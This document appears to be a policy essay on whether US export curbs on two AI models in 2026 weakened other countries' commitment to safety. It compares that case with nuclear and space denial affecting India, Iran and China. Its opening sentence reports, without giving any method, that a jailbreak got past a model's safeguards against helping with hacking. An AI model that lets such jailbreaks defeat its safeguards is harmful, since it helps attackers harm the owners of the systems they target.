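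A jailbreak that bypassed the model's safeguards against helping with hacking seems to have triggered the controls, as Alvin Graylin and Rosenwasser explain. Officials also worried about misuse by military intelligence in China and Russia, according to techpartner.news' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. On June 26 the department let selected partners use Mythos again. It then withdrew the controls entirely. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited a new evaluation of the risk that the models would reach the wrong hands, as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. International customers got Fable back on July 1, with tighter safeguards.

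The episode happened to be a useful test of the backfire claim because it was sudden, had a clear beginning and end, and hit countries that had no prior quarrel with Washington over AI chips. Allies treated it as more than a nuisance, which would be surprising if denial turned AI into a security matter only where hostility already existed. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. Putin used almost the same image five months later. Since Macron was speaking about an ally and Putin about an enemy, the similarity suggests that the fear comes from the power to cut someone off, whatever the motive for using it.

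Others objected to the choice of target. *Emergency Pod* (Schneider 2026), a podcast from the newsletter ChinaTalk, aired the complaint that Canadians had lost access to American models while loopholes let the chips used to make such models go to China. CEPA argues that the loss of access made European and Asian customers look for less erratic suppliers, including Chinese open-weight developers. An effect in that direction is plausible, but nineteen days is too short to tell whether customers left or were only annoyed.

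The record of official reactions is thin beyond Macron's. The known reactions concern access and dependence, and they don't amount to a demand for looser safety rules. They also don't show allies welcoming the order as a safety measure, even though it had a safety rationale. The order came without published criteria, and its wording covered ordinary citizens of allied countries as well as Russian spies. Tech Policy Press notes that the United States was by then deciding case by case who could use its best models while also seeking "unquestioned and unchallenged" technological dominance. Foreign officials had reason to wonder whether the order was meant to serve safety or dominance.

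### Does sovereign AI come with weaker rules?

Sovereign AI means a country's control over the chips, data or models it relies on. It resembles self-reliance, but most governments that pursue it are not in dispute with their suppliers. If fear of being cut off leads governments to give safety less priority, we would expect these governments to be loosening their rules.

Their policies point in several directions, and most began before June 2026:

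- **European Union:** The Commission wants to raise 200 billion euros for AI, including four or five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 chips each. The EU also has the strictest binding rules on frontier risk, which since August 2025 have required developers of the largest models to assess and reduce systemic risks. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying other parts of its AI Act, mainly to make European companies more competitive.
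- **South Korea:** The government is paying for national foundation models. A law in force since January 2026 also requires safety measures for models trained with very large amounts of compute.
- **Japan:** The country is investing in domestic models as a fallback, under a 2025 law that promotes AI and contains no penalties.
- **United Arab Emirates:** It accepted American export conditions and limits on cooperation with China in return for chips. Those conditions protect American technology more than they protect anyone from a dangerous model.

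Europe's delay came seven months before the June order, so the order cannot have caused it. South Korea did not have to choose between building models and regulating them. But these governments trust their main supplier most of the time, and a country that expected a permanent cutoff might behave differently.

The safety effect of sovereign AI probably depends on which part of the technology a country wants to own. A country that trained its own frontier model would become another competitor in the race. Woodward and Rogoyski consider this out of reach for every state except the United States and China, citing estimates that a single training run may cost over a billion dollars by 2027.

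A much cheaper option is to run existing models on domestic hardware, for tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. This often means downloading open weights. If the June order pushes allies toward open models, American denial will have increased demand for the releases that are hardest to control. Woodward and Rogoyski also include a national ability to test models, at tens of millions of dollars a year, in an affordable sovereignty program, and this would directly strengthen safety. A country that did both would have models with less reliable safeguards but would be better able to detect when those safeguards fail.

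Full independence in AI is unlikely. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, found that about 70 percent of the sovereign AI projects it tracked had a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners were American. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that export controls cannot stop frontier AI from spreading, and that the US government could reduce the danger more by regulating AI at home, which they think is possible without stifling competition. Such rules would also give allies less reason for alarm.

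### The countries side by side

| Country | Technology denial | Race framing | Domestic rules | Engagement on limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran | Very high for decades, within general sanctions | Moderate, with a goal of joining the top ten | Plans and ethical principles, nothing binding on frontier risk | Suspicious of international inspection, supports a UN role |
| Russia | Very high since 2022, within general sanctions | Strong since 2017, perhaps softer in 2026 | Law on ownership, values and labels | Opposes limits on autonomous weapons, shut out of several summits |
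| China | High for chips and tools, with gaps | Present, mixed with a focus on economic use | Extensive on content and products, voluntary on frontier risk | Regular talks, supports a UN role |
| United States | Almost none | Strong | State laws on frontier models, voluntary federal testing | Talks with China, rejects global regulation |
| European Union | Two models for nineteen days in 2026 | Moderate, mostly about competitiveness | Binding rules on frontier risk | High |
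| South Korea | Two models for nineteen days in 2026 | Moderate | Binding safety duties for the largest models | High, hosted two AI summits |

The American case alone shows that denial is not necessary for strong race framing or resistance to regulation. It is harder to rule out that denial is sufficient for weak restraint, because "weak restraint" covers so many things. China has far more binding AI rules than most countries despite severe denial, so denial does not always prevent regulation in general. But none of the three heavily denied countries has binding rules on frontier risk, while both of the lightly affected allies do.

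That last contrast is uncertain support for the backfire claim because it could have arisen by chance. If denial had no effect and exactly three of these six places lacked binding frontier rules, those three would be the heavily denied countries one time in 20, since there are 20 ways to choose three places from six. The split is also less clear than this calculation assumes, because the binding rules in the United States come from states and the federal government has resisted them.

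Selection bias is a bigger problem than luck. Western governments denied technology to authoritarian rivals whose militaries worried them, and such states might avoid outside limits on AI even with full access to American chips. Iran and Russia have also been at war, Iran is much poorer than the EU, and neither has a frontier developer. Six cases are too few to separate the effect of denial from the effects of these other differences.

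Changes within one country are more informative than differences between countries, because history, income and type of government stay roughly the same. Russia already framed AI as a race, regulated it lightly and opposed a treaty on autonomous weapons before it lost access to chips. Afterwards it put more emphasis on domestic ownership and took part in fewer talks. After a brief cutoff, the allies were alarmed about their dependence but did not visibly change their safety policies. Both histories suggest that denial reliably makes governments want their own technology, but has a much less predictable effect on whether they want it to be safe.

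A better comparison may exist inside the EU. The American diffusion rule of January 2025 put 18 close allies, including Germany and the Netherlands, in its top tier, but left Poland and Portugal among the countries facing limits on chip imports. All four are subject to the EU's AI Act. The threat lasted only about four months, so few officials may have changed their minds. But researchers could compare what ministers and legislators in the two groups said about AI safety, sovereignty and the AI race before, during and after those months. If denial turns governments against restraint, hostility to the AI Act should have grown more among Polish and Portuguese politicians than among German and Dutch ones.

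## What denial did to restraint in nuclear and space programs

The chip controls are too recent for us to know how they will end, but some older cases of technology denial have run for decades. India lost access to foreign nuclear technology in 1974 and regained it in 2008. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear program in 2015 and later abandoned them. An American law has restricted NASA's work with China since 2011. All three target states continued their programs. Safety outcomes varied much more, and in India's case the United States broke off the safety talks.

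Restraint in nuclear affairs can mean accepting safeguards, which are inspections that check whether a state is diverting civilian nuclear material to weapons, or it can mean preventing reactor accidents. States that deny nuclear technology to others have mostly cared about weapons, so a country can accept more inspections without running its reactors any more carefully.

### India builds its own reactors

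In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Canada ended its nuclear cooperation with India, and the main exporting countries formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group to coordinate their controls. In *Evolution of the Indian Nuclear Power Program*, Gopalakrishnan (2002), who headed India's Atomic Energy Regulatory Board in the 1990s, describes the result as a comprehensive ban on nuclear exports to India and says the country successfully countered it over 25 years.

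The Carnegie Endowment accepts that the ban did cause long delays and cost overruns, but points out that this undermines another national belief, that the program was always self-reliant. India had used foreign help since its first research reactor.

India expanded safety oversight after the cutoff. The Department of Atomic Energy (DAE), which ran the whole program, had created an internal safety review committee in 1972. In December 1975 it extended the committee's scope to all its facilities, according to AERB's *Safety Review of Operating Nuclear Facilities*. India's first home-designed power reactors, at Narora, were the first whose safety Indian engineers reviewed at the design stage, according to AERB's *PHWR Based Nuclear Power Projects*. Earlier plants had largely used American and Canadian designs. An importer can rely on its supplier's safety analysis, so losing its suppliers probably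 gave India a reason to develop its own analysis.

But the people who checked India's reactors worked for the department that built them. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Nuclear Power in India* explains that AERB, the safety regulator set up in 1983, reports to a commission whose chairman also heads the DAE. In 2000 the government removed nuclear weapons facilities from AERB's oversight. The Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, quotes Gopalakrishnan as saying that 95 percent of the members of AERB's evaluation committees were on the DAE's payroll. It also cites India's national auditor, who found in 2012 that AERB had no authority to write or revise safety rules.

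The DAE was already supervising itself before 1974, so the embargo did not create this arrangement. It may have helped the arrangement survive, because a department that had kept its reactors running despite a foreign ban had a lot of prestige to defend itself with. Just before his term ended, Gopalakrishnan drew up a list of 130 safety issues. In Frontline's *An alarmist view on nuclear safety*, the state company that operates the reactors replied that it acted on AERB's directives immediately and that everyone involved belonged to "a single scientific fraternity". The company meant this as reassurance, but AERB, as the regulator, needed some distance from the people it regulated.

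*Safety First Kaiga and Other Nuclear Stories*, a critical study of accidents at the DAE's sites, attributes many of them to repeated inattention to good safety practice, often by managers. In one of the most serious, at Narora in March 1993, broken turbine blades started a fire that left the plant without power for about 17 hours. The turbine's British designer had warned the Indian manufacturer about the blades in 1989, but the operator had not acted on the warning. Safety information had reached India despite the embargo, and management was the bigger problem in that accident. Isolation probably did damage at Tarapur, where India's oldest power reactors ran for decades without normal support from their American builder, though nobody knows how many faults that support would have caught.

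### Who broke off the safety talks

India never lost all contact with foreign regulators. According to AERB's *International Co-operation*, India has reported major safety events at its plants to an international system since that system began in 1980. France's regulator signed a cooperation agreement with AERB in 1999, a year after India tested nuclear weapons again.

India's nuclear safety dialogue with the United States was more fragile. The United States opened it in 1994, twenty years into the embargo, and by early 1998 the two countries' regulators were planning three joint projects. These covered upgrades to existing plants, fire protection, and "symptom-based" emergency procedures, which let operators respond to instrument readings before they know what has failed. India had obvious uses for all three after the fire at its Narora nuclear plant five years earlier.

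Shirley Ann Jackson, who chaired the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, visited India in April 1998. India's tests on May 11 and 13 triggered American sanctions, and on May 29 Jackson (1998) wrote to an Indian official that it would be "inappropriate to proceed" with the projects. She had told her staff to suspend all work on them immediately. Her wording suggests that she stopped the work because she thought continuing would be improper, rather than because a law forbade advice on fire safety.

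The talks stopped for almost five years. *US, India resume nuclear safety dialogue* (Sengupta, 2003) reported that the two governments agreed in November 2001 to resume them and that an American delegation arrived in February 2003. India's government told the upper house of parliament that the visit had reactivated cooperation and added two subjects, one of them the renewal of reactor licenses (Rajya Sabha, 2003). Nine meetings followed over roughly the next five years, and two young AERB officers each spent a year with the American regulator.

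The ban on nuclear trade was still in force for most of that time, so the United States could evidently discuss reactor fire safety with India while refusing to sell it reactors. In March 2005, also under the ban, India ratified the Convention on Nuclear Safety, which requires members to submit to questions from other countries. India later answered 143 of them. The convention has no penalties, so this was a modest commitment, but it is evidence against the idea that denial makes a state reject safety cooperation.

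The contact has been fairly durable since then. AERB (2025) describes a meeting in Maryland from August 6 to 8, 2025, which opened on the day President Trump signed an order raising tariffs on India.

### What India gave for access

In July 2005 President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh announced a plan to restore nuclear trade. India would separate its civilian and military facilities and open the civilian ones to inspectors from the IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency. India put 14 of its 22 power reactors, including some still under construction, on the civilian list. *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India* (Congressional Research Service, 2011) reports that a December 2006 law let the president waive parts of the Atomic Energy Act, that Congress approved the agreement in October 2008, and that it entered into force that December.

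The exchange produced a kind of restraint that 34 years of denial had not, but India kept its weapons and eight reactors outside the inspections. Critics warned that imported uranium would free Indian ore for bombs. The deal also did not make the regulator, AERB, independent, and India's parliament gave it a basis in statute only in December 2025.

Restored access did not end self-reliance either. Left-wing parties withdrew their support from Singh's government over the deal in 2008, and the government survived a confidence vote by 275 to 256. In 2014 Singh's successor, Narendra Modi, was still praising India's self-reliance in nuclear technology, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in India*.

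Supporters of denial can reasonably answer that Washington could offer access only because it had withheld it. But that is a case for using denial as leverage rather than as a way to stop a program, and leverage produces restraint only when the denying state is willing to give something up.

### Iran's limits and their collapse

Iran made a larger bargain in July 2015. It accepted unusually thorough inspections and strict limits on enrichment, the process that concentrates the type of uranium that fuels reactors and bombs. In return, the United States and other powers lifted many sanctions. The dates and stockpile figures below come mostly from the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025).

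| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| January 2016 | The deal takes effect, with a cap of about 203 kg of uranium enriched to at most 3.67 percent |
| May 8, 2018 | The United States withdraws |
| May 8, 2019 | Iran begins to drop its commitments step by step |
| February 23, 2021 | Iran stops carrying out all of them, including the extra inspections |
| June 2022 | Iran removes the IAEA's monitoring equipment for the deal |
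| June 13, 2025 | Israel attacks. Iran has about 9,875 kg of enriched uranium, 441 kg of it at up to 60 percent |
| July 2, 2025 | Iran enacts a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA |

The stock just before the attacks was about 49 times the cap. The 60 percent material was close to weapons grade and, by the IAEA's usual measure, would have been enough for about ten bombs if enriched further.

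Iran kept its commitments under the 2015 nuclear deal for more than three years, including the last year, after the United States had withdrawn. Iran had agreed to the deal despite American sanctions dating back to 1979, which counts against the idea that denial makes a state permanently unwilling to accept limits. The limits collapsed after the United States took back the sanctions relief it had promised, and the timing makes the American withdrawal the best explanation for Iran's first breaches in 2019.

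Iran's later steps had more causes. In 2020 an explosion damaged its main enrichment site, and assassins killed its leading nuclear weapons scientist, Mohsen Fakhrizadeh. Days after his death, parliament passed a law that ordered higher enrichment and fewer inspections unless sanctions ended. Iran started enriching to 60 percent in April 2021, less than a week after another act of sabotage. Iran removed the IAEA's equipment in June 2022 as the agency's board was rebuking the country.

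The sanctions Washington reimposed in 2018 fell mostly on oil and banks, and Iran had never regained normal access to Western nuclear technology. Iran's experience is therefore better evidence about the effects of breaking a bargain over restraint than about the effects of technology denial on its own.

War has been the main obstacle to inspection since June 2025, though it is no longer the only one. The IAEA stopped all field verification again in February 2026, when another war began, and managed a routine inspection at the Bushehr power plant about three months later (IAEA, 2026). In June, Iran and the United States agreed on a memorandum under which Iran would at least dilute its enriched uranium and the United States would waive sanctions without permanently ending them (AP, *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions*, 2026). The memorandum expired after sixty days, before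 the planned peace talks had taken place, according to MercoPress' *The Washington-Tehran memorandum expires without talks ever having opened* (2026).

By November the IAEA did not know the location of a fourth enrichment plant that Iran had declared the day before the 2025 attacks (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026). The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and argued that no technical reason now keeps inspectors out (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). If they are right, the refusal is political. Fear of another attack would give Iranian leaders a motive, largely unrelated to sanctions, to hide their uranium.

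### China in orbit

The Wolf Amendment, which Congress passed in 2011, bars NASA and the White House science office from spending money to "coordinate bilaterally in any way" with China (quoted in Payload's *A Debate on the Wolf Amendment*). Its sponsor, Representative Frank Wolf, worried about religious persecution and stolen technology. Secure World Foundation's *Engaging with China on Space Activities* notes that the law does not officially rule out joint work. NASA can proceed if it first certifies to Congress that the activity would not give China sensitive technology. Caltech's *Wolf Amendment For NASA Funding and Work With JPL* says the law generally allows work that includes other countries.

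China built a space station despite the law, launching the first module in 2021. The law's effect on safety is harder to see, because it doesn't cover the US military, which issues most American collision warnings. The military tracks objects in orbit and warns other countries, including China, of possible collisions. NASA and the Chinese space agency also belong to the same international committee on space debris, and in early 2021 they exchanged data to keep their Mars probes apart.

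China and the United States still had little contact about avoiding collisions in orbit. In December 2021 China complained to the United Nations that its space station had twice moved to avoid satellites belonging to the American company SpaceX. The United States replied that it knew of no Chinese attempt to raise the matter with anyone beforehand. In October 2025 a NASA official said that China's space agency had just contacted NASA for the first time about a possible collision, and had offered to move its own satellite.

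The law may have delayed that message, since Chinese officials had little reason to write to an agency that could not freely reply. But China's poorer tracking data for much of the period and its military's heavy involvement in the space program may also explain the delay. Denial evidently did not prevent the message, which came when American technology controls were much broader than in 2011.

Officials sometimes applied the law more widely than its text required. In 2013 NASA staff barred Chinese scientists from a conference on distant planets, and the agency reversed the decision after Wolf said his law did not require it. Such caution can also discourage contact about safety.

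In January 2007, before the Wolf Amendment, China committed its most reckless act in orbit by destroying one of its own satellites in a weapons test. The test created more than 3,000 pieces of trackable debris, and China has not repeated it. This is weak evidence against a backfire effect, because the United States had been restricting satellite exports to China since 1999. China also has its own reasons to want less debris. In November 2025 it postponed the return of three astronauts after signs that debris or a tiny meteoroid had hit their spacecraft, according to The Space Review's *Revisiting the Wolf Amendment after 15 years*. Objects that small usually can't be tracked, so better warnings would not have helped, but stricter rules on creating debris might have.

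In a debate published by The Aerospace Corporation (2025), the analyst Dean Cheng defends the law as a guard against excessive optimism about changing Chinese behavior and argues that it leaves plenty of other channels open. The military's warnings support his second point, but they also show that safety contact continued mainly where the law did not apply.

### Threats that work before anyone carries them out

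India and Iran already had nuclear programs when the heaviest sanctions began. Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, argues that such cases make sanctions look less effective than they are. He finds that since American law made the threat of sanctions credible in the late 1970s, they have failed to stop existing weapons programs but have deterred other states from starting them.

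States deterred by the threat of sanctions are easy to overlook. Suppose ten states consider building a bomb, and eight of them depend heavily on American trade or protection. The threat stops those eight, while the other two go ahead despite being sanctioned. Sanctions will have failed every time Washington imposed them, even though the threat worked on eight of the ten states.

Scholars have received this argument fairly well. Reviewers for ISSF, a forum on international security, called the emphasis on American sanctions in Miller's later book convincing. But deterrence depends on how much other countries need the United States. Bell et al. (2023) argue that a worsening balance of power, political polarization and reduced legitimacy are making American nonproliferation policy less effective.

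Miller uses states' dependence on the United States to explain which ones give in, while the political scientist Etel Solingen looks at who governs them. In *The Political Economy of Nuclear Restraint* (1994), she argues that coalitions pursuing economic liberalization are more likely to accept regional nuclear agreements than inward-looking, nationalist ones. A government that relies on exporters and foreign investors has a lot to lose from isolation, but one that relies on protected industries and the military may gain from it, because sanctions remove foreign competitors and discredit politicians who favor openness.

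Singh fits this account well because he had opened India's economy as finance minister in 1991. Iran also fits, since President Hassan Rouhani promoted the 2015 nuclear deal as a way to attract foreign investment. After the United States withdrew, hardliners won control of parliament, which voted to cut inspections, and then won the presidency. India in 1998 fits less well, because the nationalist government that tested nuclear weapons also continued to open the economy.

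In POSSE's *Sanctions, Statecraft, and Nuclear Proliferation*, Solingen observes that closed autocracies, the most frequent targets of pressure, should also be the least vulnerable to it, yet she counts two or perhaps three successes among four major cases since the 1990s. One success was Libya, which gave up its nuclear program in 2003.

Libya also had a clear way out, because the United States lifted most of its sanctions after the weapons equipment was gone. But a way out has to be believable as well as clear. Western air power helped rebels overthrow Libya's leader, Muammar Gaddafi, in 2011, and the United States left the Iran deal in 2018. Any government that now receives a similar offer can cite both events as reasons to doubt it.

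### Why chips are harder to bargain over than uranium

The chip controls resemble the cases in which denial worked badly. China already had a large AI industry in 2022, so by Miller's reasoning the controls came too late to deter it. Keeping Nvidia's best chips out of China also gives Huawei more customers, which strengthens the side that Solingen would expect to resist outside limits. The controls could succeed as a deterrent only by keeping other countries from ever trying to build a frontier model, and the cost of building one already discourages most of them.

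The United States has also never said what China would have to do to regain access to the best chips, whereas India knew which reactors it had to open to inspectors and Iran knew how much uranium it could keep. A policy of keeping as large a lead as possible cannot easily include a condition for restoring access. Proposals to trade chips for safety commitments would set one, but they would still face problems that nuclear negotiators did not have.

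Inspectors could estimate Iran's stockpile of enriched uranium to a tenth of a kilogram. Chips can also be counted, but improving methods let the same number of chips produce more capable models each year, so a fixed cap would gradually allow more dangerous systems. India could list its civilian and military reactors separately, but an AI company cannot divide its work this way when the same model repairs software for one customer and finds ways to break into it for another.

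China also has far more ways to retaliate than India did in 1974 or Iran did in 2018, because American manufacturers need its rare earths. That makes it harder to force China into a bargain, but it also gives Washington a stronger reason to keep one, which it lacked with Iran.

Exempting safety contacts carries over to AI more easily, because it requires no trade. The Commerce Department could write such an exemption into its rules for the subjects that RAND considers safer to discuss, such as incident reporting. Delay would do more harm than it did for reactors. American and Indian regulators were able to revive their old projects after almost five years because the reactors had hardly changed. AI changes faster, and ChatGPT did not exist five years before the Shenzhen summit.
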